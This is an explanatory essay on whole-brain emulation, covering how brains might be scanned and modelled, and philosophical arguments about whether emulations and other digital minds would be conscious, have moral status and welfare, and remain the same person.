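# How whole-brain emulations and other digital minds would develop, and what their welfare would require

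## What an emulation is, and three ways a digital mind could begin

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the internal workings of a particular brain closely enough to think and act as that brain would. It is one kind of digital mind, which is any mind that runs on a computer. The makers of a digital mind could copy it from a brain, grow it from an infant-like start or design it. Nobody has built an emulation of a human being. If somebody does, the result may be a mind that learns, changes as it ages and can suffer, and its makers would need to know what is good and bad for it.

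The engineering literature contains little about that. Much of it goes back to a May 2007 workshop at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which avoided ethics and personal identity. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) turned the workshop's material into a technical roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field's progress in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* and also left out both subjects.

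One hypothesis in the roadmap makes the omission matter more. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that builders would not have to understand how a brain produces thought. A database of the brain's small parts, and the rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, should be enough to reproduce it. If they are right, a team could build a working mind without knowing why it works or how it feels.

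### From a brain to a running model

The first measurements have to come from living brains, since dead tissue shows structure but not activity. Researchers record which cells fire, when, and in response to what.

The rest of the scanning happens after death and destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into sections often tens of nanometres thick, and image each section with an electron microscope, which can show single synapses (the junctions where one neuron signals to another). A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue with a polymer until light microscopes can resolve synapses. It also lets researchers label particular proteins.

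Software then lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice. It sometimes cuts one neuron into pieces or fuses two into one, and people have to find and correct the errors. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which others. Jain and Lichtman (2026) call it "the foundational blueprint of brain function". Very little of the human brain has been mapped this way. The largest piece imaged finely enough is about a cubic millimetre of cortex from an epilepsy operation, or 0.00007 per cent of a brain. The images filled 1.4 petabytes. Of the roughly 16,000 cells in the piece, the original release included 104 that experts had checked, which took more than three and a half hours per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a whole human brain imaged at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, well over a million times as much data.

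A wiring map leaves out how strongly each synapse acts and how readily each cell fires. Those properties depend on receptors, ion channels and other molecules that electron microscopes mostly miss. Modellers therefore represent each neuron with equations whose parameters they adjust until the model behaves like a real cell. Schons, the review's project lead, writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a simple neuron model has hundreds of parameters and a detailed one often has millions. There are very little data from human brains for setting them. One study used high-density probes during surgery to record about a hundred of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons at once, for ten to twenty minutes. Building a human emulation would therefore require inferring what cells do from their structure and chemistry, and nobody has yet shown that this works.

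Computing power is further along. A team at Fudan University in China ran a network of 86 billion simple model neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, at a speed 65 to 119 times slower than real time. According to Schons, the delay came mostly from communication, because processors sat idle until signals arrived from neighbouring processors. The network had about as many neurons as a human brain, but its wiring did not reproduce any real person's connections, because the team had extrapolated it from an MRI scan far too coarse to show a single cell.

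The last step is embodiment, which gives the model a real or virtual body through which it senses and acts. Sandberg and Bostrom describe three linked programs. A brain emulator produces nerve signals, a body simulator turns them into movement and sends sensations back, and an environment simulator supplies the world the body moves in. A robot can replace the last two. Sandberg and Bostrom think a short test could do without a proper body, but a long-lived human emulation would need one. They point to evidence that people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual deficits within a few days.

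Scanning only the brain could be unpleasant for the emulation, because it would lose some learned control of the body that resides in the spinal cord. A generic spinal cord might adapt to the new brain, but Sandberg and Bostrom compare the time needed to rehabilitation after an injury, so the emulation would experience months in an essentially paralysed body. The cord has about one ten-thousandth as many neurons as the brain, so scanning it too would add very little work.

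### Why a good imitation is not enough

A simulation, as both technical works use the term, matches a system's outputs without reproducing the internal processes that cause them. An emulation produces the same outputs by running the same internal processes, at some chosen level of detail.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a large language model, a program that learns the statistical patterns of text, trained on one person's diary. The model might copy the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the diarist would find the memory where the brain had stored it, or report that there was none. The diary holds far too little information to determine what the diarist's brain was like, because many different brains could have written the same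 pages. *Whole Brain Emulation*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, lists building a model from someone's writings and personality tests as one proposed route to emulation. By this definition, the result would be a simulation, even if its conversation were convincing.

Sandberg and Bostrom also state the distinction formally. A brain has a state x(t) at time t, which changes by a rule f in response to inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). Its outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A computer model has its own state X(t), rule F and output function G. The model simulates the brain if, starting from a matching state and given the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F is the same rule as f when the two sets of states are matched one-to-one.

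If an emulation had to match the original brain exactly, no brain could be emulated. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences between the emulation and the brain would grow until the two behaved differently. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. An emulation that met this standard would behave in a way the person could have behaved, but it would not predict what the person would actually have done.

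Emulating a brain "at some chosen level of detail" also relies on a large and uncertain assumption that detail below some scale doesn't matter, just as the exact currents in a chip don't matter to the sums it does. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants placed that scale somewhere between models of firing neurons and models that also track the chemicals inside each part of a cell. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation may be infeasible if no such scale exists.

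In the web edition of their review, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli and colleagues set a minimum for what counts as an emulation: nearly all the neurons, an accurate connectome, a diversity of cell types, neurons at least as detailed as simple spiking units, and activity on the timescale of real firing. That summary omits plasticity, the changes in connections and cells by which a brain learns and develops, so a model could apparently meet the minimum and never learn anything. Schons, writing alone, includes changes in wiring among the requirements for any viable emulation, which makes his standard more useful for questions about how a digital mind would develop.

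### Three first moments

An emulation of a scanned adult would start with memories, a language, perhaps a trade, habits, and attachments to people who may still be alive. Sandberg and Bostrom require an emulation of an individual to keep "most memories and skills" of the brain it came from, which allows for losses that the emulation might not notice. It would lack its old body and, at first, much of its old situation. It would not have to grow up, but it would have to keep learning to live as a person does.

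An emulated infant starts from a baby's brain or a model of one. It would have reflexes, some ability to sense, the ability to learn, and whatever temperament its wiring produces. It would have no language, no life story and hardly any attachments, and it would still have to develop nearly all of what makes an adult a particular person.

That makes plasticity far more important. An emulated adult whose connections were frozen might still talk sensibly for a while, like a patient who cannot form new memories, but an emulated infant would remain an infant. A slightly wrong learning rule would also do more damage, because its errors could build up over years of growth and shape who the child becomes. There is little data for getting the rule right. Zanichelli and colleagues note that in every species they reviewed, the longest recordings of brain activity are at least a hundred to a thousand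 times shorter than the animal's lifespan.

The third case is a designed mind that learns from experience. Its makers choose its structure, its learning rule and what it treats as success, rather than copying a brain. It may start with a great deal of built-in competence or almost none, but it inherits nothing that would help an observer guess what it wants. According to *Whole brain emulation*, a profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, an emulation would probably share the motives of the brain it came from, while it is unclear whether many other forms of AI have goals at all, or which. 80,000 Hours also doubts that human motives would survive unchanged in so strange an environment. Even so, someone caring for an emulated adult could start from what hurts and pleases people, knowledge that might be useless for a designed mind.

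Real projects may not fit these cases neatly. Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will almost certainly have to pool data from many brains. A generic adult emulation might have an adult's abilities but no personal past, a combination no human has ever had. Another proposal listed on LessWrong would replace a living brain with computers piece by piece, so the digital mind would have no clear first moment.

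### Saved states, copies and running speed

An emulation is a program and a large body of data, so unlike an animal, it can be stored as it is at one moment. Its operators can later restart or duplicate it from this stored copy, called a saved state. If they restart it after a month, it remembers nothing of that month. Two copies started from the same saved state remember the same life up to the moment of saving, then diverge as their experiences differ. LessWrong's entry mentions backups as a safeguard for an emulation that experiments with changing itself.

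Running speed is the subjective time an emulation lives through per unit of clock time:

subjective time = speed factor × clock time

An emulation with a speed factor of 1 runs at the speed of an ordinary person's brain, and one with a factor of 0 is paused. The Fudan network ran at a factor of about 1/120, so it needed around ten hours of computing to simulate five minutes of brain activity. At that speed, an emulated infant would need about 2,160 years to live through eighteen years of growing up. At a factor of 10, it would need just under twenty-two months.

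High speeds make mistakes worse. If something goes wrong as the staff leave for the night, an emulation running at 100 times normal speed lives through 33 days before they return eight hours later. Copying also increases the total time exposed to a mistake. A hundred copies running at normal speed live through a combined hundred days every day, though each remembers only its own.

Speed also affects who and what an emulation can interact with. A virtual world can run at the emulation's pace, but a robot body or a human visitor cannot always match it, and Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to run slowly if computing power is scarce. Running faster limits how far apart an emulation's computers can be. Signals take about a millisecond to cross a brain along its fastest fibres, and light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so the computers running a real-time emulation can be at most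 300 kilometres apart without adding delays. For an emulation running 100 times faster than real time, the limit is three kilometres.

### Sentience, moral status and welfare

Sentience is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, as a dog does and a vase does not. Welfare is how well or badly a being's life goes for it. The writer Holden Karnofsky uses the term "digital people" for human emulations and their digital descendants. According to an EA Forum entry on the term, he thinks they would have the same moral standing as humans. That view needs an argument, part of which depends on contested theories of consciousness.

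Philosophers usually sort accounts of welfare into three kinds. On hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and little pain. On desire theories, it goes well to the extent that the being gets what it wants, whether or not it finds out. Objective-list theories hold that several things are good for a being in themselves, typically knowledge, friendship and achievement alongside pleasure. An emulated woman might live happily in a comfortable virtual house with a scripted character whom she takes for her husband. On hedonism, nothing is wrong. On a desire theory, her life goes worse because she wanted to live with her husband and does not. On an objective-list theory that includes knowledge and real relationships, she is worse off in both respects. The theories face more difficulty with minds that begin in the other ways. A newborn has few desires to satisfy, and a designer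 could give a mind only desires that are trivially easy to meet. A simple desire theory would rate that designed mind's welfare highly, even though this seems like cheating.

### The evidence available

No human emulation exists yet. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, describes one as "likely a few decades away". Schons's optimistic date is the late 2040s, and he allows that it could take 20 to 50 years longer. Until then, claims about how an emulation would grow up and fare have to rest on indirect evidence. Philosophical arguments address whether it would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original. Simulations of animal brains, above all the fruit fly's, show what a copied wiring diagram can do. Research on children and young animals shows what growing brains need, and researchers have also built simulated infants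 to study early learning. Other evidence comes from forecasts based on economic theory or surveys of experts.

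## Arguments about whether an emulation would be conscious and have moral status

An emulation of a person would say that it was conscious because the person would have said so, so its claim would not establish that it was. Examining its internal activity would not establish this either, because that would show only the activity its makers had set out to copy. Philosophers therefore argue about which properties of a brain give rise to experience and whether a computer running an emulation would have them.

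### The case for consciousness

Most of the case that an emulation would be conscious rests on functionalism, the view that mental states depend on how a system's parts interact, whatever they are made of. A functionalist might describe pain as the state that is caused by injury and leads to distress, protest and avoidance. On this view, anything with a state in that role is in pain. Elamrani (2025), in *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness*, traces functionalism to Hilary Putnam's work in the 1960s. Its computational form, which treats the mind as software and the brain as hardware, is now the most popular analytical approach to mental life.

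*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) quotes a short, related argument about emulations by Tyler Bancroft. Bancroft argues that the brain produces consciousness and that brain cells obey the laws of physics, so mathematics can describe them to any desired precision and computers can solve the equations. Bancroft concludes that we must "consider the possibility of consciousness in computational simulations of brains". The premises support only this modest conclusion. They establish that a computer could work out what a brain will do, but not that doing so would produce experience, just as a computer can solve the equations for a hurricane without making anything wet. Functionalism would close that gap, but it needs separate support.

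Critics of the view that a brain's organisation is enough for consciousness have long relied on strange cases. Ned Block imagined a hundred billion people each playing the part of one neuron and signalling to one another by radio. Together they would reproduce a brain's organisation, but Block found it implausible that the crowd would have experiences of its own. John Searle imagined a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding them, and concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) replies to cases like Block's that it seems just as odd for a mass of neurons to have experiences, yet it does. He offers his own arguments to try to resolve this conflict between intuitions.

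### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers argues that if a system is conscious, any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation has the same kind of experiences. He calls this principle organisational invariance. A description of a functional organisation lists a set of components, the states each can be in, and the rules by which each component's next state depends on the previous states of all the components and on outside inputs. "Fine-grained" means detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. Chalmers accepts that an unconscious duplicate of a person is conceivable, but claims that the actual laws of nature rule it out.

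The fading qualia argument takes its name from the philosophers' word for the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. It assumes the opposite of what Chalmers believes and tries to derive something absurd:

1. Suppose that a silicon duplicate of a conscious person, with the same functional organisation, experiences nothing.
2. Engineers could get from the person to the duplicate by swapping one neuron at a time for a chip that does the same job, and the organisation would stay the same throughout.
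3. Somewhere along the way, experience either stops at a single swap or fades.
4. It does not stop at a single swap, because no known law of nature makes a whole field of experience depend on one cell.
5. It does not fade, because that would produce a rational, attentive person who is wrong about nearly everything he experiences.
6. So the supposition is false, and the duplicate is conscious.

Chalmers illustrates the fifth step with Joe, whose brain is half silicon. At a basketball game, Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences only tepid pink and murky brown. He complains about the noise but hears only a distant rumble. Chalmers distinguishes Joe, who reasons perfectly well, from some blind patients with brain damage who insist that they can see, because their reasoning is impaired.

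Critics have disputed nearly every step. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, cites Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao for the hypothesis that only living cells could have a conscious brain's fine-grained organisation. If they are right, engineers could not carry out the swaps. Chalmers replies that his principle would survive, because it covers only systems that share this organisation. But it would not support the claim that an emulation is conscious if the emulation lacked that organisation.

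Searle denies that Joe would be mistaken. In his version, the patient knows he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report seeing a red object. Chalmers objects that no process in the patient's head corresponds to this new panic, because the remaining neurons do what they did before and the chips do what the lost neurons did. I find this reply convincing against anyone who thinks beliefs depend on what goes on in a brain.

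Block disputes the claim that nothing is wrong with Joe. He argues that Joe's introspection fails completely, and that calling Joe healthy because his organisation matches a healthy person's assumes what Chalmers has to prove. Mogensen thinks the objection exposes a real weakness in Chalmers's argument, but that a better statement of the argument might fix it.

Mogensen disputes the claim that Joe's experience must either stop suddenly or fade. If an experience is identical to a certain pattern of brain activity, as water is to H2O, then it can be indeterminate whether the experience is present, because "brain activity" is a vague term. Similarly, if someone replaces the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, one speck at a time, at some stage it is indeterminate whether the statue is a bronze of Aristotle, but it is never a bronze of anyone else. It could likewise be indeterminate whether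 Joe has the original vivid experience, but certain that he has no other, so nobody in the series would be both definitely conscious and wrong about what they are experiencing.

This response has two drawbacks. It requires that consciousness have borderline cases, which Chalmers and many others find hard to accept, though Mogensen points out that a sharp boundary is also hard to believe in, given that people evolved from single cells. It also requires that the parts of an experience exist only as parts of a whole. If they could exist separately, engineers could replace the visual neurons first and leave a man who hears normally and has no visual experience but insists that he sees.

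Mogensen argues that philosophers who think vague words have hidden sharp boundaries can accept that experience stops suddenly. If someone writes a sentence about bright yellow socks again and again, pressing more lightly each time, the socks it describes stay bright until there is no sentence left. Experience could likewise stay vivid until the activity that carries it no longer counts as brain activity. Both replies show that a person who already ties consciousness to biology can keep that view without absurdity, but they give no reason to adopt it.

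Chalmers's second argument concerns what an experience is like. If the silicon duplicate sees blue where the person sees red, then two systems in the series must differ in at most a tenth of their parts and yet have noticeably different experiences. Engineers could build the silicon version of that tenth, install it in the person's head as a backup, and add a switch. Each flip would make the apple on the desk look blue instead of red, or red again, but the organisation would never change, so the person would notice nothing. Chalmers calls these shifting experiences dancing qualia and thinks it absurd that an attentive person could miss the shifts.

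A critic has to deny that such a change must be noticeable, and could do so by arguing that noticing a change means comparing the present with a memory of a moment ago. If the switch also changes how the remembered colour seems, the two will match. Running the experiment would not settle this, since Chalmers expects the subject to report constant red. Mogensen notes that Chalmers once thought this argument stronger than the fading qualia argument but now prefers the fading one. The argument still matters for welfare, because if experience could be inverted while behaviour stayed the same, an emulation that thanked its carers might be in pain.

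A brain with chips in place of neurons still differs from a program on a server. To connect the two cases, Chalmers imagines replacing the neurons with tiny people, who gradually take over one another's tasks and keep written records of each component's state, until one person does all the work. A conventional computer resembles that last person, with relatively few processors updating billions of records. Chalmers holds that the experience survives if the causal organisation does, even among marks on paper. Someone could accept his whole argument about the chips and still reject this extension.

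### Mandelbaum's doubts about functionalism and detail

In *Everything and More* (2022), Eric Mandelbaum begins his objections to emulation by questioning the scope of functionalism. Beliefs seem to consist in the role they play, because a state that perception never caused, and that never combined with desires to produce action, would hardly count as a belief. But Mandelbaum doubts that functionalism extends to the experience of seeing green, which doesn't seem to consist in a role.

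He then compares three theories of consciousness. On higher-order thought theory, a mental state is conscious when the mind has a thought about it. On global workspace theory, it is conscious when it is available to many mental processes at once, such as reasoning and speech. An emulation could meet either condition. On the biological theory, which Block defends, consciousness depends on the specific machinery of brains, perhaps on how they convert information between electrical and chemical forms.

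Block's main evidence comes from experiments that George Sperling published in 1960. People briefly saw three rows of four letters. If a cue then picked out a row, they could name three or four letters from it, whichever row it was. Without a cue, they could name only three or four of the twelve. Block infers that they consciously saw all the letters but had access to only a few, so consciousness cannot be the same thing as access. Other researchers dispute that reading. Even if Block is right, the result is evidence against theories that equate consciousness with access, not against conscious emulations. An emulation would copy far more than access, including whatever activity sustained the unreported letters.

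Mandelbaum's other argument is that a connectome leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine that can switch a cell from steady firing to bursts or silence a whole circuit. They act on every neuron and synapse in the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Drugs can calm people, excite them or make them hallucinate, probably without altering the wiring. Mandelbaum concludes that a supporter of emulation must either accept the biological theory or become a "subneural functionalist", who thinks the important organisation lies below the level of the neuron.

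The economist Robin Hanson replies in *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that nearly everyone who discusses emulation has expected it to require more than the wiring between neurons. The 2007 workshop poll supports this. Many of these people therefore already believed roughly what subneural functionalism claims. If the view is correct, emulations would be harder to build, and might be impractical if they needed detail down to single molecules, but it gives no reason to think a sufficiently detailed emulation would feel nothing.

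Mandelbaum also argues that an emulation without feeling would lack motivation, since wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, and that without desires it might lack beliefs too. Hanson replies that an emulation by definition has the same input-output behaviour as the original, so employers could use it without caring whether its motives were real. The technical literature calls something that meets this definition a simulation. A commenter who had studied under Mandelbaum objects that a copy of the wiring alone would behave differently, perhaps like a listless version of an energetic person. Carers could detect that change in behaviour, but not a lack of feeling in an emulation that behaved exactly like the original.

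### Whether the hardware matters

Supporters of integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, reject the inference from chips to programs. They start from features they think every experience has, such as being unified and specific, and ask what a physical system would need to have them. Their measure, Φ (phi), is roughly how much a system's parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, conclude that digital computers running faithful simulations of a human brain "would experience next to nothing". Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, calls this a particularly strong form of anti-functionalism, since it applies even to a simulation that copies every neuron and synapse.

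In integrated information theory (IIT), Φ, the measure of integrated information, depends on a system's physical connections. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) describes three small systems that count coins. They give the same outputs for the same inputs, but their parts affect one another differently, so they have different causal structures under the theory. IIT also implies that a system whose signals only run forward cannot be conscious, however intelligent its behaviour. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a conventional computer would probably break down into many parts with little causal structure of their own, whatever software it ran. Under IIT, a silicon brain with a causal structure very like that of a natural brain would be conscious.

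On this theory, an emulation could be a conscious person on brain-like chips but have almost no consciousness on a server, even though it would have the same memories and make the same complaints on both. Its operators could end its experience by moving it to another machine, and it would report no change.

Functionalists reply that integrated information theory is hard to test. If an unconscious system can match everything a conscious one does, no experiment that relies on behaviour or reports can show that the difference in structure matters. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) responds that theories should be compared on how well they explain human consciousness. It also cites a worked example in which a standard computer simulates a simple integrated system but has a fundamentally different causal structure. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025)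 reports that Chalmers asks why a conventional computer would not have some Φ, since the theory tells investigators to search all subsystems and levels of description for the highest Φ.

The replacement argument also applies here. If a silicon brain is conscious and a program is not, experience must stop or fade somewhere as each tiny worker takes on more jobs, even though the subject would keep describing the basketball game. Supporters of the theory can accept that result because they already distinguish what a system does from what it is, but it is still a serious drawback.

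### Views that tie consciousness to living bodies

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises Anil Seth's biological naturalism as the view that consciousness functions to regulate a precarious body that has to keep itself in existence. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) draws on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who held that living systems make and maintain their own parts in a way no machine can. On this view, hunger both triggers eating and matters to the body that has it. If an emulation's virtual body were no longer fed, the emulation might report hunger, but the computer running it would work as well as before.

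*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) cites Ciaunica and colleagues for a developmental version of this argument, in which a mind must be "grown" through a history of bodily struggle to stay alive. On this view, training an AI does not qualify because it adjusts numbers on hardware that stays the same, while an embryo builds its own body. An emulated infant would learn and rewire itself, but its hardware would not change, so it would fail this test, as would an emulation of a scanned adult.

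A functionalist's reply should depend on what a living body is supposed to contribute to consciousness. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) argues that biological naturalism can count as functionalist, because a different physical substrate might have the same causal powers. It discusses Milinkovic and Aru's proposal that consciousness needs a biological style of computation, which mixes continuous and discrete signals, cannot be divided neatly into levels, and depends on how the system uses energy. *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI* (2026) treats such views as a guide to which kinds of information processing matter. On these views, an emulation must reproduce more features of the brain, some of which may require unusual hardware.

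If consciousness requires a system that actually maintains itself, adding detail to an emulation will not make it conscious. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) suggests that the question may then be whether an artificial system could be a self-maintaining individual in informational terms. An emulation that had to secure its own computing power might come closer than one whose operators guaranteed it. The unpleasant implication for welfare is that the makers would have to put the emulation's survival at risk to make it conscious. A functionalist can also ask what happens to Joe's consciousness when half his brain has been replaced by chips, which do not metabolise.

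Flux's *The myth of mind uploading*, an essay based on a talk in Vienna in February 2026, puts the probability of uploading making people immortal at basically zero. Its main argument is that functionalists abstract a pattern of rules from a continuous tangle of bodily processes and then mistake the pattern for the mind. The essay also calls computational functionalism an untestable dogma and compares neural replacement to the Ship of Theseus, whose planks the Athenians replaced one by one. New planks serve as well as old ones because planks are separable parts with definite shapes, in a machine with a definite function.

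A functionalist can answer that a running emulation is also a physical process, and that calling it a map assumes it lacks the properties that matter. The map objection is stronger against a conventional computer, where layers of software connect the voltages to the model neurons. The two sides' claims are about equally hard to test, because no experiment on an emulation could confirm that only living things feel. The ship comparison weakens the replacement argument only if neurons, unlike planks, have no definite function that a substitute could perform, which is the doubt Mogensen finds in Godfrey-Smith and Cao. Better models of neurons could provide evidence about this.

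### What grounds moral status

Even if an emulation were conscious, we would still need to explain why it mattered morally and how much. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo et al., 2024) describes consciousness and robust agency as two possible routes to moral status. Robust agency involves certain forms of planning, reasoning and choice of action.

Sentience is the least demanding criterion for moral status. On this view, an emulated adult and an emulated infant would both have moral status if they could feel good or bad, and the infant would not need language or a life story. Researchers disagree about when human infants begin to have experiences, so it would also be uncertain whether an emulation of a very early brain had them.

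Interests are harder to separate from sentience than they seem. McKeown's *What do we owe to Novel Synthetic Beings* uses Stephen Puryear's distinction between what matters *for* a thing and what matters *to* it. Harvesting may matter for a wheat plant even though nothing matters to it. A scanned adult would care about many things, including what happens to people outside the computer. An emulated infant would want little beyond comfort and contact, but it would also have an interest in growing up well that it could not yet understand.

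Agency matters most if emulations feel nothing. An unfeeling copy of an adult might still make plans and object to deletion, which could give it moral status if agency is sufficient for that. But if Mandelbaum is right that desire requires feeling, the copy would have no real desires to frustrate. An unfeeling emulated infant would have a weaker case, because it could not make plans either and would have no claim to moral status based on its current abilities.

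The same problem about infants is more serious for accounts of moral status based on sapience, the capacity for self-reflection and autonomous decision. McKeown reports wide agreement that this capacity gives humans full moral status. A scanned adult would have it if the copy was good. Babies lack it, but philosophers usually grant them full moral status because they have the potential to develop it. They grant the same status to people in comas or with severe disabilities because those people once had the capacity or because it is typical of humans. Matthew Liao bases such rights on "belonging to the kind of beings that typically have the relevant attributes".

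The view that infants have moral status because of their potential is hard to apply to an emulated infant. A human baby develops if people feed and care for it, but an emulated infant develops only if its operators keep supplying computing power and let its neural connections change. If they froze those connections, they would remove its potential and, on this view, owe it less, which gives them an incentive to stunt it. The view may also cover too much. A saved state of a baby's brain could become an adult if somebody ran it, but few people would give a file on a disk the moral claims of a child. A defender could restrict the view to minds that are already running, but would then have to explain why running matters so much if experience is not the reason.

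Whether an emulated infant belongs to the same kind as human babies depends on how kinds are defined. It does not if the kind is the biological species, but it does if the kind is minds with a human brain's organisation. If the kind is emulated infants, nobody can say what is typical of it, because no emulated infant has ever grown up. Sentience does not depend on how kinds are defined, so it is the safer basis for an emulated infant's claim not to suffer, but it does not settle whether that infant has the full moral status of a human child.

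McKeown adds that what we owe a being depends partly on its body, which shapes what it can do and so what it comes to value. A scanned adult would already have preferences formed in a human body, but an infant that grew up in a virtual body might form preferences that humans found hard to understand. McKeown warns against assuming that a being has no morally relevant capacities just because we cannot understand it.

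### The no-relevant-difference argument

In 2015, Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argued that some possible artificial beings would deserve the same moral consideration as humans. Their argument does not require first settling what grounds moral status. Its first premise is that if one being deserves a certain degree of moral consideration and another does not, some relevant difference between them must explain why. Its second is that there could be artificial beings that do not differ from humans in any relevant respect. Schwitzgebel and Garza hold that only psychological and social properties are directly relevant, so being made of silicon rather than cells makes no moral difference in itself.

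A good emulation of an adult is an obvious candidate for such a being. The argument also applies to infants, since an emulated infant with a human baby's psychology would deserve what the baby deserves unless someone could identify a relevant difference. But if babies matter because of their potential or their kind, those would be relevant too, and the difficulties with both would apply again.

Someone who accepts Block's biological theory, integrated information theory or biological naturalism can grant the first premise but deny that a program on a conventional computer satisfies the second, because the program would lack experience and that would be the relevant difference. The argument can therefore persuade only people who already think emulations would be conscious, or who think agency is enough for moral status.

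Other objections apply even if the emulation is conscious. One is that humans may favour their own kind, as parents favour their own children. That might justify doing more for humans, but it does not show that an outsider counts for less in its own right, and people have used similar reasoning to excuse racism. Another is that an emulation owes its existence to its makers, who may therefore decide how to treat it. But parents also bring children into existence and gain no right to mistreat them. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that the makers are instead indebted to the emulation. In a passage that Chomanski quotes, they give the manager of a simulated world "the obligations of a god". A third objection is that a being with backups is easier to replace, which depends on whether a copy would be the same individual.

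### Emulations as an anchor for other digital minds

Some people use emulations to reason about digital minds that are not copied from a brain. If an emulation would have moral status without being biologically alive, then biological life is not necessary for moral status. Whatever is necessary must be something an emulation has, such as a pattern of processing, and other digital minds might have it too.

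The next step is to test which features moral status requires by imagining emulations that lack them one at a time. If someone tormented an emulation for a few minutes, deleted it and started on another, the victims would have no future and no lasting memories, yet the torment would still seem wrong. A continuing life therefore does not seem necessary for moral status. Similar cases cast doubt on the need for a physical body. The capacity to feel good or bad remains the strongest candidate for a requirement, so researchers should look for signs of it in other systems. For instance, they might check whether a language model represents emotions along the same dimensions as people do, from pleasant to unpleasant and from calm to excited.

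An emulation is a useful starting point for arguing about other digital minds only for people who accept that the emulation is conscious. Under integrated information theory, an emulation on a conventional computer is no better a starting point than any other program. For a functionalist, the emulation does refute the claim that only living things can matter morally. But it is much weaker evidence that any other particular digital mind matters, because an emulation shares almost all of a human brain's organisation, and its moral status doesn't show which part of that organisation is responsible. A language model might share the geometry of human emotions but lack the part that gives the emulation moral status.

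A language model's resemblance to humans may not show that it feels anything, because it learns from human writing and would probably need some representation of emotion to predict the next word well, whether or not it had feelings. An emulation's emotional states would come from the brain that had them. Comparing digital minds with humans can also miss suffering, since a designed mind might suffer in a way that looked nothing like human suffering. Removing features one at a time may not show what moral status depends on, because it might depend on several features together, with no single one necessary.

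Long and colleagues look for features that particular theories treat as sufficient for consciousness or agency, such as a global workspace, and ask how likely it is that the theory is right and that the system has the feature. This method doesn't require comparing the system with a human, so it can be applied to a mind with no human ancestor, though its results are only as good as the theories behind it.

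## Arguments about identity: copies, pauses, edits and growing up

An emulation could be conscious, and matter morally, without being the person whose brain it copies. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would have the same kind of experiences, but if somebody killed Chalmers, the twin's survival would not save him. So even if experience depends only on a brain's organisation, a scanned person might still die and leave behind a very good copy.

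Once the emulation is running, its operators can copy it, pause it for a year, restore it to last month's saved state or rewrite part of its memory. Each time, somebody has to judge again whether the same individual is still there.

### What makes someone the same person

On biological accounts, a person lasts as long as a living brain or body does. On psychological accounts, a person lasts as long as there is psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that link a person at one time with a person at another. An old man may remember nothing of being six, but he remembers being forty, at forty he remembered being twenty, and so on back to childhood. On closest-continuer accounts, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her, provided the relation is close enough.

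The philosopher Derek Parfit thought identity matters less than people suppose. He imagined surgeons moving each half of a man's brain into a separate body, so that two people wake up with the man's memories and character. The man cannot be both people, and nothing makes him one rather than the other. Parfit concluded that he is neither, but that the outcome is about as good as ordinary survival, because each person has the psychological links to him that make survival worth wanting. *Utilitarianism and Interests* describes the outcome as "relevantly like double survival".

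If the emulation is conscious, the accounts lead to these verdicts:

| Account | The scan destroys the brain | Chips replace the brain bit by bit | The scan leaves the original alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | The person dies | The person dies at some stage | The person lives on in the original body, and the emulation is somebody else |
| Psychological continuity | The person survives | The person survives | Both continue the person, who cannot be both |
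| Closest continuer | The person survives as the emulation | The person survives | The person survives as the original |
| Identity is not what matters | What matters survives | What matters survives | What matters survives twice |

Biological theorists could disagree about gradual replacement. Those who tie survival to the whole organism could say that a man with a silicon brain in a living body is still alive, as a man with a pacemaker is. That argument would no longer apply once his body was gone and his mind ran on a server.

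Philosophers disagree about what makes someone the same person over time. In a 2009 survey of 931 professionals that Chalmers cites, 34 per cent accepted or leaned towards a psychological account and 17 per cent towards a biological one. Respondents also considered a teletransporter that destroys a body and rebuilds it from new matter, which raises much the same problem as a destructive scan. Thirty-eight per cent said the person would survive and 31 per cent said the person would die. Even among supporters of psychological accounts, 22 per cent said the person would die.

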